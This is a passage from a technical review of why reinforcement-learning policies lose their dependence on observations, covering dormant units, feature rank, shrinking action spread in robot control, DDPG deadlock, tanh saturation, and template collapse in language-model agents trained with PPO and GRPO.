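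PFO measures how much the features have changed since the start of the current batch, so they can still drift a long way over many batches. The tests also used the games and robots where the collapse had been worst. They provide good evidence that PFO helps an agent that would otherwise collapse, but little evidence about its effect on an agent that wouldn't.

#### Sharing layers with the critic

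The policy and the critic can share all their layers except the last, so both train the same features. On Phoenix and Name This Game, which give frequent rewards, sharing prevented the lowest feature ranks and the worst returns, although it also reduced the highest ranks. On Gravitar, where rewards are scarce, sharing made the features collapse. To check that the scarce rewards were responsible, Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards on Phoenix, and sharing became harmful there too.

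#### Changing the optimiser

Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, scales each update using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. These averages may be out of date once the policy has changed. Moalla and colleagues tried resetting them after every batch and, separately, shortening the memory for squared gradients from about 1,000 updates to about 10. On Atari, both changes lowered the pre-activation norm, raised feature rank and sometimes improved performance, but neither was enough to prevent collapse.

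All these experiments used small networks without normalisation layers, weight decay or memory. Moalla and colleagues therefore caution that the results may not hold for other designs.

### What later research has confirmed

Several later studies count dormant units, whose average activity is very low compared with the rest of their layer. Dormant units are a looser category than dead units, because they may still respond weakly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) trained PPO agents on sequences of changing tasks, and the share of dormant units rose in every setting with ReLU units. It rose faster when the effects of the actions were reversed than when noise was added to the observations.

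A network's units can become dormant even when the task stays the same. This happened to between 40% and 45% of units in *PRIME* (2026), where a multi-agent version of PPO controlled simulated drones that provide emergency communications. *AltNet* (2025) describes a similar rise in inactive units in SAC, along with a fall in the rank of its features.

Dormancy doesn't occur in every task, and it doesn't always indicate damage. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, the simulated half-cheetah and the physics tasks of the Kinetix benchmark produced almost no dormant units. On MountainCar, where a car must rock its way up a hill, many units were dormant from the start because the observations barely vary while the agent acts at random. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one on the same task helps to distinguish damage from dormancy that was present from the start.

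Restarting dormant units doesn't always restore the network either. One version of PPO in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* reset them regularly and kept their share close to zero. In some settings, the rank of its neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly an update on each input changes the output on every other input, still fell. A low rank means that updates on different inputs change the network in few independent directions, which is the condition under which clipping fails in the two-state example. In *PRIME*, return also dropped abruptly for a variant of the method that had few dormant units.

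### Feature rank can rise in a struggling policy

Research on legged robots has weakened the case for using feature rank as a measure of health. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation for Spot, a four-legged robot. They used plain networks and SimBa networks, which add normalisation and shortcuts between layers. They then raised the number of PPO epochs from 5 to 10, much as in the Atari experiments. The table compares the policies after about 1,000 rounds of training, averaged over five seeds.

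| Network | Feature rank, 5 epochs | Feature rank, 10 epochs | Gait reward, 5 epochs | Gait reward, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, smallest | 76.1 | 83.9 | 6.35 | 5.92 |
| Plain, largest | 68.2 | 92.4 | 8.45 | 7.35 |
| SimBa, one block | 94.7 | 112.6 | 7.16 | 7.22 |
| SimBa, two blocks | 97.3 | 123.6 | 8.12 | 8.05 |
| SimBa, four blocks | 92.3 | 121.2 | 8.34 | 8.20 |

More epochs raised the rank of every network, whereas they had lowered it in the Atari agents. The gait reward stayed about the same for the SimBa networks and fell for the plain ones, so a rising rank doesn't prove that a policy is better. These results don't refute the Atari results, because the two studies used different tasks, networks and definitions of rank.

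In *PRIME*, ordinary PPO agents had a higher feature rank than the improved ones (about 9 to 10, compared with 7), despite having far more dormant units. *PRIME* proposes that weak, noisy outputs from the dormant units raise the rank by adding dimensions that carry no useful information.

Tommaselli and colleagues also retested PFO on flat ground, using three robots and two types of network. PFO raised feature rank in all six comparisons but changed the reward by only −5% to +3%. The networks without PFO had trained stably, so there was no collapse to prevent. PFO may still protect against collapse, but this result gives no reason to expect it to improve the performance of an agent that already trains stably.

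### Another cause in robot control

Policies for robots can also lose their ability to learn because their actions become too precise. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO policies whose motor commands have mean μ and spread σ. The gradient of the log-probability of a command a with respect to the mean is

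(a − μ)/σ².

A typical command lies about σ from the mean, so this gradient has a typical size of 1/σ. If training shrinks σ from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about ten times as large. The curvature of the objective grows as 1/σ², so it becomes a hundred times as large, and an update of the same size is much more likely to overshoot. Grieco and colleagues proved versions of both results for PPO's clipped objective, under some technical conditions. They confirmed the approximate rates by repeatedly resetting σ while training a simulated robot arm.

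The main test was Slippery Ant, where the friction between a simulated ant and the ground changes every 2 million steps. Over 100 seeds, standard PPO eventually collapsed. Changing Adam's settings delayed the collapse, and adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, prevented it. The regularised agents also kept a larger σ.

Grieco and colleagues then trained standard PPO without the penalty, but forced σ to follow the same path as in the regularised agents. This version performed about as well as the regularised agents, so on this benchmark the penalty seems to work mainly by keeping σ from shrinking. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to σ² also prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other successful methods, so stable updates alone were not enough for the ant to adapt.

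Resetting σ to its starting value also helped after a sudden change. When Grieco and colleagues locked one joint of the simulated arm, policies with a reset σ learned the altered task within 100 rounds of training. On a real arm with 50 target positions, the policy trained with a reset scored 0.045 on average and the others about −0.01. They tested only one trained policy per method on the real arm, so the evidence across training runs comes from the simulation.

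This finding revises the explanation for some robot policies but can't account for the Atari results, since those policies choose from a list of actions and have no σ. A shrinking σ also lowers entropy, while the collapsed Phoenix agents had high entropy. The Slippery Ant experiments didn't test whether the failed policies had stopped responding to their observations. A small σ might help explain the robot policies' extreme probability ratios in the earlier study, because a slight shift in the mean then greatly changes an action's probability.

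### Normalisation, resets and larger networks

Layer normalisation directly addresses the all-dead state. For each observation, it shifts and rescales the inputs to a layer's units so that they average zero. Unless the inputs are all identical, some must then be positive, so the ReLU units can't all output zero. However, learned offsets can undo this protection, and the units could still give the same outputs for every observation.

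The best evidence that normalisation makes PPO more reliable comes from *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026). Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task. Layer normalisation and a method that rescales the last hidden layer's output either narrowed the gap between PPO's good and bad runs or raised its overall performance. For SAC, the gap mostly stayed the same or widened. They measured returns rather than features, so PPO may have improved for reasons other than fewer collapsed representations.

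In tests by Tommaselli and colleagues, the effect of layer normalisation and of shortcuts between layers depended on the network. Adding layer normalisation raised the reward of the largest plain network from 289 to 363 but lowered that of the smallest from 334 to 240. Removing the shortcuts cut the four-block SimBa network's feature rank from 79 to 6 and its reward from 361 to 256, but hardly changed the smaller SimBa networks. They ran each variant only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

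Batch normalisation can make the problem worse. It normalises each unit using the current batch during training but stored averages during evaluation, so the same weights define two slightly different policies. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) reports that adding batch normalisation to PPO led to a catastrophic fall in reward, and attributes this to a growing mismatch between the two policies.

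Resetting parts of a network is a more drastic remedy. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three simulated bodies with noisy sensors or motors, and reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with sensor noise. Resets alone worked better than resets combined with layer normalisation at every level of sensor noise, but worse with motor noise. In the hardest settings, the main failure was that the critic's value estimates grew out of control, rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

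No remedy has proved best in every setting. In a survey of about 50 methods, Klein and colleagues find that general-purpose regularisation often outperforms techniques designed specifically to preserve plasticity. Resets are a partial exception, since they have worked well under sensor noise.

Making the network larger doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large networks with all their connections developed more dormant units in the critic, and their gradients collapsed late in training. Equally large networks with many connections removed mostly avoided both problems.

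### Action collapse is an ordered pattern

The term "action collapse" refers to something quite different. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, use it for a pattern in which the features of all states with the same best action gather at one point. The points for different actions lie as far apart as possible, at equal angles. With K actions, the cosine of the angle between any two of them, measured from their common centre, is

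−1/(K − 1).

The directions for two actions are therefore opposite, and those for four actions are about 109.5 degrees apart. The one-feature policy that plays the lamp game perfectly has this structure for K = 2.

A policy with this structure ignores differences between states that call for the same action but responds fully to differences that change which action is best. If each of four actions is best in a quarter of the states and the policy always picks the right one, its input dependence is 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. Its features need only three dimensions. The collapsed Phoenix policy also had a very low feature rank, but its features were all at the same point and its input dependence was zero.

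Zhou and colleagues observed action collapse in a small grid world, where the agent had explored every state and each action was best equally often. They also found it in a car-racing game, but not in Breakout or Pong. When they fixed the output weights in the action-collapse arrangement from the start and trained only the rest of the network, rewards improved and learning sped up across more than ten environments. Even with these fixed weights, if dead units make all the features zero, every action gets a score of zero and the policy chooses uniformly at random.

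## Which ordinary training settings push a policy towards one fixed action?

A policy can also settle on one action while its hidden units work normally. Possible causes include the network's initialisation, input scaling, action limits, how often the policy acts, and extra terms in the training objective. The evidence is uneven because most studies measure return rather than how much the policy's actions depend on its inputs. Some common warnings are based only on simple arithmetic or practitioners' experience.

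### Starting out unresponsive

Many implementations deliberately start with a policy that hardly responds to its observations. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated locomotion tasks to compare more than 50 design choices. They recommend making the weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller than usual. The layer outputs Wφ(s) + b, so when W is close to zero, the output is close to b for every observation.

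Smaller last-layer weights alone raised the score on the Humanoid task by 66%. The score averages returns over the whole of training, so it reflects fast learning as well as a good final policy.

This start is usually harmless because the features φ(s) are nonzero and differ between observations, so the first updates can make the output depend on the observation. A network whose last hidden layer is dead may have equally low policy variance, but training can't easily raise it.

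There is strong evidence that this initialisation speeds up learning on the five tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not measure input dependence, so their results don't show how often a policy stays as unresponsive to its observations as it was at the start of training.

### Observations on the wrong scale

Suppose an altimeter reads either 100 or 101 metres, and the right action depends on which. A tanh unit with a weight of 0.1 receives an input of 10 or 10.1, and its two outputs differ by less than a billionth. Observation normalisation subtracts the average reading and divides by the standard deviation. If the two readings are equally common, they become −1 and +1, and the same unit outputs −0.0997 or +0.0997.

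When inputs are in different units, early learning may depend almost entirely on the largest one. If one input is a thousand times larger than another, the same change in weight has a thousand times more effect through the larger input.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found input normalisation crucial for good performance on every task except Hopper, and recommend always using it. This is strong evidence that scaling affects the score. Practitioners often explain the effect by saying that the policy can't use badly scaled inputs, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure this.

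### An actor stuck at its limit

When rewards are rare, a policy can get stuck at an extreme action even though the agent keeps finding the reward. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) demonstrates this on a simple task. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. Moving below 0 earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 50 steps.

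DDPG trains an actor, which outputs one action for each state, and a critic, Q(s,a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s. Each update moves the actor's action in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises, judged only by the slope at the current action. The agent can get stuck as follows:

1. Both networks start with outputs close to zero. Training changes them even before the agent finds a reward. In a version of the task without any reward, the actor quickly drifted to +0.1 or −0.1 in every state in all ten runs.
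2. Suppose the actor has drifted to +0.1, away from the reward. Random exploration still sometimes moves the agent left, so the critic learns that moves below 0 are worth 1 point.
3. For every other move, the critic's target is the discounted value of continuing with the actor's own action. This is zero, because the actor always moves right. The critic therefore settles at 1 where s + a < 0 and at 0 everywhere else.
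4. Around a = +0.1 the critic is flat, so its slope is zero and the actor doesn't move.
5. The critic's targets depend on the actor, so they don't change either. Both networks have stopped learning.

Matheron and colleagues proved that if the critic has exactly this shape, neither network changes from this state. Better data didn't help stuck agents, which failed to recover even when the optimal policy took over data collection after 20,000 steps.

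DDPG failed on 6% of random seeds with its usual exploration noise. With a 10% chance of a completely random action at each step, it still failed on about 1% after 100,000 steps. With these random actions, every run that found the reward in the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of runs that had not found it in the first 1,600. The actor drifted the wrong way about half the time, but the critic, a neural network, usually smooths the jump from 0 to 1, which leaves a slope for the actor to follow.

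Moving left is always the best action in this task, so the best policy is itself constant. The experiment therefore shows an agent stuck on the wrong constant action, rather than one that fails to use useful observations. In a task where the best direction varies, the same deadlock would make the policy input-insensitive.

SAC and a second method both quickly reached 100% success on the simple task. SAC's actor samples actions from a distribution, while the second method samples 100 actions and moves the actor towards the one with the highest critic value. The second method also outperformed DDPG on versions of Reacher and HalfCheetah with rare rewards. This suggests that the deadlock occurs in larger tasks too, although other faults may have contributed to DDPG's weaker results.

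### Extreme actions can still depend on the observation

Many policies bound their actions by passing a raw output u through tanh, so a = tanh(u). This multiplies the gradient by 1 − a², which is 0.19 at an action of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. If u varies between 3 and 5 across observations, the action varies only between 0.995 and 0.9999. The action is then nearly constant even though u still depends on the observation, and the small gradient slows any recovery.

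However, extreme actions are sometimes correct. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) used a task where a cart must stop at a target as fast as possible, so the best policy is full thrust one way, then full thrust the other. Shamass compared ordinary SAC with two versions that add an extra push towards whichever action limit the critic favours. The return is minus the number of steps, and the best possible return was about −30.3.

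| Version | Return | Episodes reaching the target | Steps with at least 0.9 of full thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | −31.6 | 100% | 32% |
| Extra push at all times | −195.5 | 2% | 99% |
| Extra push only near the limit | −108.6 | 58% | 5% |

Shamass describes the policy in the second row as locked to the limit without switching direction. The third row shows that a policy can also fail while taking few extreme actions. The results are averages over ten seeds, so the effect of the extra push is clear, but standard SAC doesn't include that push.

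Saturation is also common in ordinary training. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined a trained SAC policy with stable performance and found that 46.4% of its raw outputs lay where the tanh gradient was below 0.05. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on one humanoid maze task, 0.7% of action components were above 0.95 in size for one method and 92.3% for another. These counts ignore the direction of the action. A motor that always runs at full power, either forwards or backwards, can still carry 1 bit of information about the observation, so a test should check whether the direction changes with the observation.

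Several remedies keep u out of the flat region. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) clips u before applying tanh. *VRL3* (2022) penalises large values of u. This prevented saturation, although saturation had not seemed to hurt performance much on its robot-hand tasks. In *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023), SAC's entropy term kept a simulated humanoid's actions mostly out of the flat region. The 46.4% figure suggests that the entropy term gives only partial protection.

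Policies that choose from a list of actions can saturate too, when one action's probability gets so close to 1 that the agent rarely tries the others. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) created this saturation artificially in a small task. The ordinary training method recovered from mild saturation but not from the most severe.

### Critics that separate the observation from the action

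A critic can predict returns well and still recommend the same action everywhere. Suppose its estimate is the sum of one term for the observation and one for the action:

Q(o,a) = f(o) + g(a).

The difference between any two actions a and a′ is then

Q(o,a) − Q(o,a′) = g(a) − g(a′).

The observation cancels out, so the greedy action (the one with the highest estimate) is the same for every observation. An actor trained on the critic's slope has the same problem, because that slope is g′(a) for every observation. If g rises steadily, the actor's output moves to its upper limit in every state.

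In the lamp game, suppose the lamp is red 60% of the time and a critic of this form learns from random button presses. Its least-squares estimates are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, whichever colour the lamp shows. So the agent always presses left and averages 0.6 points instead of 1.

Such a critic can have a small prediction error. Suppose each round also gives 0 or 10 points, equally often, depending on a number that the agent can see but not influence. The critic now accounts for 99% of the variance in reward. The remaining 1% includes all the information the agent needs to match its button to the lamp.

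Medical statisticians face the same problem when they choose treatments. *A single-index model with a surface-link for optimizing individualized dose rules* (2020) credits Qian and Murphy with showing that the best treatment rule depends only on interactions between the treatment and the patient's characteristics. In *Sequential Advantage Selection for Optimal Treatment Regimes*, Fan, Lu and Song (2014) warn that selecting variables for prediction can discard some that predict poorly but are critical for decisions.

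A critic that is linear in the observation and the action, with no products between them, always has this form. A neural network can learn the missing interaction, but we can't tell from the algebra how often it fails to. One can check by computing Q(o,a) − Q(o,a′) for each pair of actions over a batch of varied observations. If the difference barely changes across observations for every pair, the critic provides almost no training signal for the policy to vary its action with the observation.

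### Acting too often

If an agent makes a new decision every δt seconds, each action lasts only δt seconds and can change the reward and the next state only slightly. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that, for smooth problems,

Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(δt),

where V(s) is the value of the state and O(δt) is a term that shrinks at least in proportion to the time step.

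If the better of two actions earns 1 more point per second, its advantage per decision is 0.1 points at ten decisions per second and 0.001 points at a thousand. A critic with a typical error of 0.01 can rank the actions reliably in the first case but not in the second. The greedy policy is then constant if the critic's errors favour the same action in every state, and erratic if they vary between states. The proof therefore implies poor choices, but not necessarily input-insensitive ones.

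Short time steps also weaken exploration. Tallec and colleagues proved that brief random actions average out as the steps get shorter, so the agent ends up close to a single predictable path and learns little about the alternatives.

In their experiments, with five runs per setting, DDPG's return fell with shorter time steps on Ant and HalfCheetah and became more variable on Pendulum. They propose learning V(s) and a rescaled advantage A(s,a) separately, with Q = V + δt·A, so that A doesn't shrink with the time step. Judged by return alone, this method worked well across different step lengths on Pendulum, Bipedal Walker and Ant, but less clearly on HalfCheetah.

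Later work builds on the theory without repeating the experiments. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) and *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) both start from the vanishing difference between actions and propose new algorithms. Andrychowicz and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that skipping every other frame improved performance on two of their five tasks, but their agents mostly used PPO, which Tallec and colleagues left out of their study.

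### Entropy bonuses and smoothing penalties

A large entropy bonus pushes a policy towards choosing at random, whatever it observes. In the lamp game with equally common colours, the best policy under a bonus of 0.2 points per nat matches the lamp 99% of the time and has an input dependence of 0.94 bits. These fall to 73% and 0.16 bits at 1 point per nat, and to 55% and 0.007 bits at 5 points per nat.

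The claim that this happens in larger control tasks rests mainly on practitioners' belief. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that entropy terms helped significantly only on HalfCheetah, but they weren't looking for strengths that cause harm. Removing the term can also hurt performance. When Shamass turned it off in ordinary SAC in a driving simulation, the return fell from 162 to 138, although this comparison used a single seed.

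Designers of robot controllers often penalise rapid changes of action, because jerky commands wear out motors. A strong enough penalty makes a constant action the best choice. Suppose the agent in the lamp game pays c points whenever it changes buttons, and the lamp changes colour with probability s in each round. If the agent never changes buttons again, being on the right button rather than the wrong one is worth

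D = 1 + (1 − s)D − sD = 1/(2s),

because a change of colour turns the advantage into an equal disadvantage. Changing buttons is worthwhile only if c is less than D. With s = 0.5, a penalty above 1 point makes the agent keep the same button forever. With s = 0.05, this takes more than 10 points, so a moderate penalty suppresses responses to fast changes first.

The claim that smoothing penalties make trained policies input-insensitive rests on arithmetic and practitioners' belief, and the one relevant experiment points against it. In a flight-control study, *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025), actors without a smoothing penalty reached tanh inputs of 5 to 10, where the gradient factor is at most 0.001. With the penalty, the factor stayed above 0.6 in one actor and above 0.85 in the other. The penalty kept the actors out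 of saturation, probably by preventing the violent swings that drive an actor to its limits.

### Averaging several policies

Developers sometimes combine policies by averaging their action probabilities. Galozy proved that this can reduce a policy's use of remembered information. If d is his 0-to-2 measure of how much the actions depend on an earlier clue, and the first policy has weight α, then

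d(mixture) ≤ α·d(first) + (1 − α)·d(second).

The mixture's response to the clues is the weighted sum of the two policies' responses, and these may partly or wholly cancel, as in this example:

| Policy | Chance of going left after clue A | Chance of going left after clue B | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both policies use the clue fully, but their mixture ignores it. Losing all sensitivity to the clue is unlikely in practice, because if the first policy is right, the second is always wrong and nobody would include it. A more realistic mixture gives the first policy a weight of 0.7 and a policy that always goes left a weight of 0.3. This mixture goes left every time after clue A and 30% of the time after clue B, so d falls from 2 to 1.4, whereas mixing policies that respond identically would not lower d.

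The proof applies to averages of action probabilities. Averaging the weights of two networks can have quite different effects, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Galozy argues that averaging weights carries a similar risk, but the proof doesn't establish this.

Galozy's recurrent networks lost their dependence on their input only when the mix of training situations was severely unbalanced. When one situation made up 60% of further training, d ended at 1.94. Performance began to deteriorate only when that share exceeded about 95%.

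### A poor result caused by overreaction

An agent that can't see everything may learn a much worse policy than the best one it could represent, even while responding to what it does see. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, analysed a control problem in which an agent observes a quantity, v, that both the agent and a hidden quantity push on. The agent's command is −kv, so the gain k measures how strongly it responds to v.

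The best gain, 1.649, has a control cost only 10.4% higher than that of the best possible controller. Learning instead settles on a gain of 24.79, which is about fifteen times too high and has a control cost 35% above that of the best gain. This shortfall comes from overreaction, so it is not evidence of input-insensitivity.

The critic causes the error because it can't observe the hidden quantity. It attributes the resulting fluctuations to v and greatly overestimates how bad large values of v are, so the actor raises the gain. These figures describe the average update, and individual runs moved in the same direction. Six runs that started at the best gain had raised it to about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

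Raising the setting λ makes the learner rely on observed costs for longer before using the critic's estimate, which nearly eliminates the error. Increasing λ from 0 to 0.999 lowers the resting gain from 24.79 to 1.55 and the excess cost from 35% to about 0.1%. Raising λ also helped in tests with PPO, while giving the networks the last 32 observations did not.

In three of five PPO runs with λ = 0.9 and a fixed amount of exploration noise, the measured gain first rose and then fell to roughly zero. Gözel has no explanation for this. The fall suggests a loss of responsiveness but doesn't prove it, because the measured gain is only the slope of a straight line fitted to the agent's actions, and a policy that reacts in the same way to v and −v also has a slope of zero.

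These policies were still responding to their observations. Without any control, v has a variance of 1 in this system, so an agent that always does nothing has a cost of 1.0, and any other constant action has a higher cost. The three runs ended with costs between 0.344 and 0.360, lower than any constant action could achieve.

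## Why do language-model agents drift into the same reasoning for every input?

A language-model agent usually writes out some reasoning before it acts. Training can leave this text fluent and varied but unrelated to the situation, which is called template collapse. The leading explanation is that the rewards often carry too little information to separate good reasoning from bad, and other forces in training then shape the text and weaken its dependence on the input. Experiments support the first part of this explanation reasonably well, but the evidence about what the other forces are is much weaker.

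### The echo trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first described the problem, in a slightly different form that it calls the echo trap. The researchers trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on three small tasks: a choice between two gambles with suggestive names, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake. On the gambles and Sokoban, success rose and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. Early in training, the model's reasoning about the gambles weighed the names and likely rewards in many different ways, but later it repeated fixed phrases. The reasoning also got shorter, falling from 66 tokens to 18 on the gambles and from 307 to 90 on Sokoban over 200 training steps.

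The spread of rewards among attempts from the same starting state often fell before the average reward did. In a Frozen Lake run with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Sokoban, both fell near step 10. A small spread does not by itself indicate a problem, because an agent that always succeeds has no spread. The Frozen Lake agent was performing close to its best when its spread dropped.

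Training only on the starting states with the largest spread helped. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of starting states delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% avoided it. This helped GRPO less.

The echo trap resembles low-entropy collapse more than template collapse, since the text became repetitive even for a single input. A result in *RAGEN* suggests a simpler explanation for both kinds of collapse. Agents trained to act on Sokoban without writing any reasoning solved 20.7% of puzzles, against 21.5% for agents that reasoned. On a version with unfamiliar symbols, the agents that wrote no reasoning did better, solving 26.2% against 18.8%. If an agent can act just as well without its reasoning, the reward does little to make that reasoning follow the input, and the agent loses no reward by using a template.

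### Input dependence falls first

The follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, appeared in April 2026 and then at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Wang and colleagues used seven environments:

| Environment | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets, without being able to pull them back | +10 for solving, +1 or −1 for moving a box onto or off a target, −0.1 per action |
| Frozen Lake | Cross a grid without falling into a hole, with 2% of moves going astray | 1 for reaching the goal |
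| MetaMathQA | Solve a mathematics problem, with several tries | 1, halved after each wrong try |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | 1 if correct, 0.1 for using the right numbers with a wrong result |
| SearchQA | Answer a question by searching | Correctness and efficient searching |
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a request | How well the product fits |
| DeepCoder | Write a program | Number of tests passed |

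The main model was Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight language model with 3 billion parameters. The four algorithms were PPO, GRPO and two GRPO variants. One variant, DAPO, discards groups of attempts that all earned the same reward. The other, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Training lasted up to 400 iterations, each with 128 attempts, normally 16 for each of 8 prompts.

Without any countermeasure, retrieval accuracy (the share of reasoning traces that cross-scoring matches to the right prompt) fell well before task success did. Conditional entropy stayed high throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. Checking output format would also have missed it, because some runs had near-perfect formatting but low input dependence.

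A format check does catch a cruder failure. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, a 2026 study of tool-using agents, a small model's output shrank to a marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by one that ends the turn. The model kept some of its underlying ability to use tools, and training it on example tool calls beforehand made the reinforcement learning stable. Unlike this model, an agent in template collapse still writes plausible text.

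The rank correlation of +0.39 between input dependence and task success comes from runs that differed in their regularisation and in how strictly they filtered the training prompts. Stricter filtering raised both input dependence and success, so the correlation may partly reflect two separate effects of the filter, and it does not show that input-dependent reasoning causes success.

### The signal-to-noise account

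Wang and colleagues divide each training update into two parts. The task gradient comes from the rewards. The regularisation gradient comes from terms that ignore the rewards: an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the one before reinforcement learning. For a prompt x with G attempts, the task gradient is

g(x) = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ sᵢ,

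where Aᵢ is the reward of attempt i minus the group's average, and sᵢ, the score, is the direction in which the weights must change to make that attempt more likely.

Suppose an agent on Frozen Lake must pass to the left of a hole on one map and to the right of it on another. In its reasoning, the agent plans to take the correct side 80% of the time on each map. If the maps are equally common, the plan has an input dependence of 0.278 bits. Let θ be the log-odds of planning correctly on the first map. The score with respect to θ is 0.2 for a correct plan and −0.8 for a wrong one.

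In five attempts on that map, the agent plans correctly four times. The table shows two possible results. In the first, the correct plans succeed and the wrong one fails. In the second, the agent falls into a later hole every time.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages | Task gradient | Gradient of the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed outcomes | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.2 four times, then −0.8 | 0.16 | −0.00022 |
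| Identical outcomes | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 five times | 0 | −0.00022 |

For the mixed group, the task gradient is (4 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8)/5 = 0.16, which makes the correct plan more likely. The identical group contains the same plans, but the rewards do not show which were better. The last column gives the gradient of the entropy bonus, using the coefficient of 0.001 from *RAGEN-2* and entropy in nats. It is negative in both groups because the bonus favours an even split between the two plans.

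If the agent were trained on both maps with only the entropy bonus for long enough, it would plan left half the time and right half the time on each. Conditional entropy would reach its maximum of 1 bit and input dependence would fall to zero, which is a small example of template collapse.

The general result is a limit on the size of the task gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of A times s can't exceed the square root of the average of A² times the square root of the average of ‖s‖². When the baseline is the average reward, the average of A² is the reward variance, so

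‖g(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R|x) · √E‖s‖².

In the mixed group, both factors are 0.4 and the gradient reaches the limit of 0.16. As reward variance shrinks, so does the limit, while the regularisation terms keep acting. A related result for partial collapse is that if the policy draws its reasoning from a shared template a fraction α of the time, input dependence falls by at least that fraction.

Wang and colleagues checked the first part of the account by sorting prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measuring the task and regularisation gradients in each. The task gradient grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the regularisation gradient stayed flat. The paper is inconsistent about the lowest group. According to the main text, its task gradients nearly vanish, but according to the plot caption, they are substantial and carry almost no useful signal. If the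 caption is right, these gradients would themselves cause damage.

### Problems with the derivation

#### The entropy bonus is small

In the worked example, the task gradient of one mixed group is about 720 times the entropy gradient, so a few mixed groups would outweigh the bonus. The ratio would differ in a real network. Adam rescales updates, so a tiny gradient has more effect when the larger ones disappear. Still, the example suggests that the bonus can dominate only when nearly all groups have identical outcomes.

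More entropy can reduce input dependence, but does not always do so. The change in input dependence is the change in marginal entropy minus the change in conditional entropy. If a bonus adds 3 bits of entropy to the text for each prompt (conditional) but only 1 bit to the text pooled across prompts (marginal), input dependence falls by 2 bits. Wang and colleagues consider this drop plausible because the bonus acts on each prompt separately.

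#### PPO does not subtract the group average

PPO, the main algorithm in the experiments, subtracts a critic's estimate instead. If all five attempts fail and the critic's estimate was 0.3, every advantage is −0.3 rather than zero. This error averages out over many attempts because the scores average to zero, but it may not cancel within one group. If all five attempts contained the correct plan, the update would be −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06, which makes the correct plan less likely. This update is about 270 times as large as the one from the entropy bonus.

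So on prompts with little reward variance, random error looks like a more serious threat in PPO than regularisation. Wang and colleagues include this error in their account and prove that updates that average to zero still move the weights steadily further from where they started. Because this random walk favours no particular direction, it can explain why reasoning gets worse, but not why it turns into the same text for every prompt.

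#### GRPO removes the limit

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. The average of the squared advantages is then 1 whenever the rewards differ at all, and the limit becomes

‖g(x)‖ ≤ √E‖s‖²,

which doesn't contain the reward variance. Suppose all 16 attempts at a Sokoban puzzle fail, but eight of them take one action fewer and so lose 0.1 points less. The standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If eight attempts solve the puzzle and eight fail, the advantages are again about +1 and −1, although the rewards now differ by about 11 points.

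Under GRPO, a group with nearly identical rewards produces a full-sized update that may reflect a trivial difference. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* proves that the minimum error of the update grows in proportion to 1/Var(R|x) if other quantities are fixed. The original argument, that the task gradient is weak, holds only for groups with exactly equal rewards. In all other groups, the problem is amplified noise.

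#### The KL penalty depends on the input

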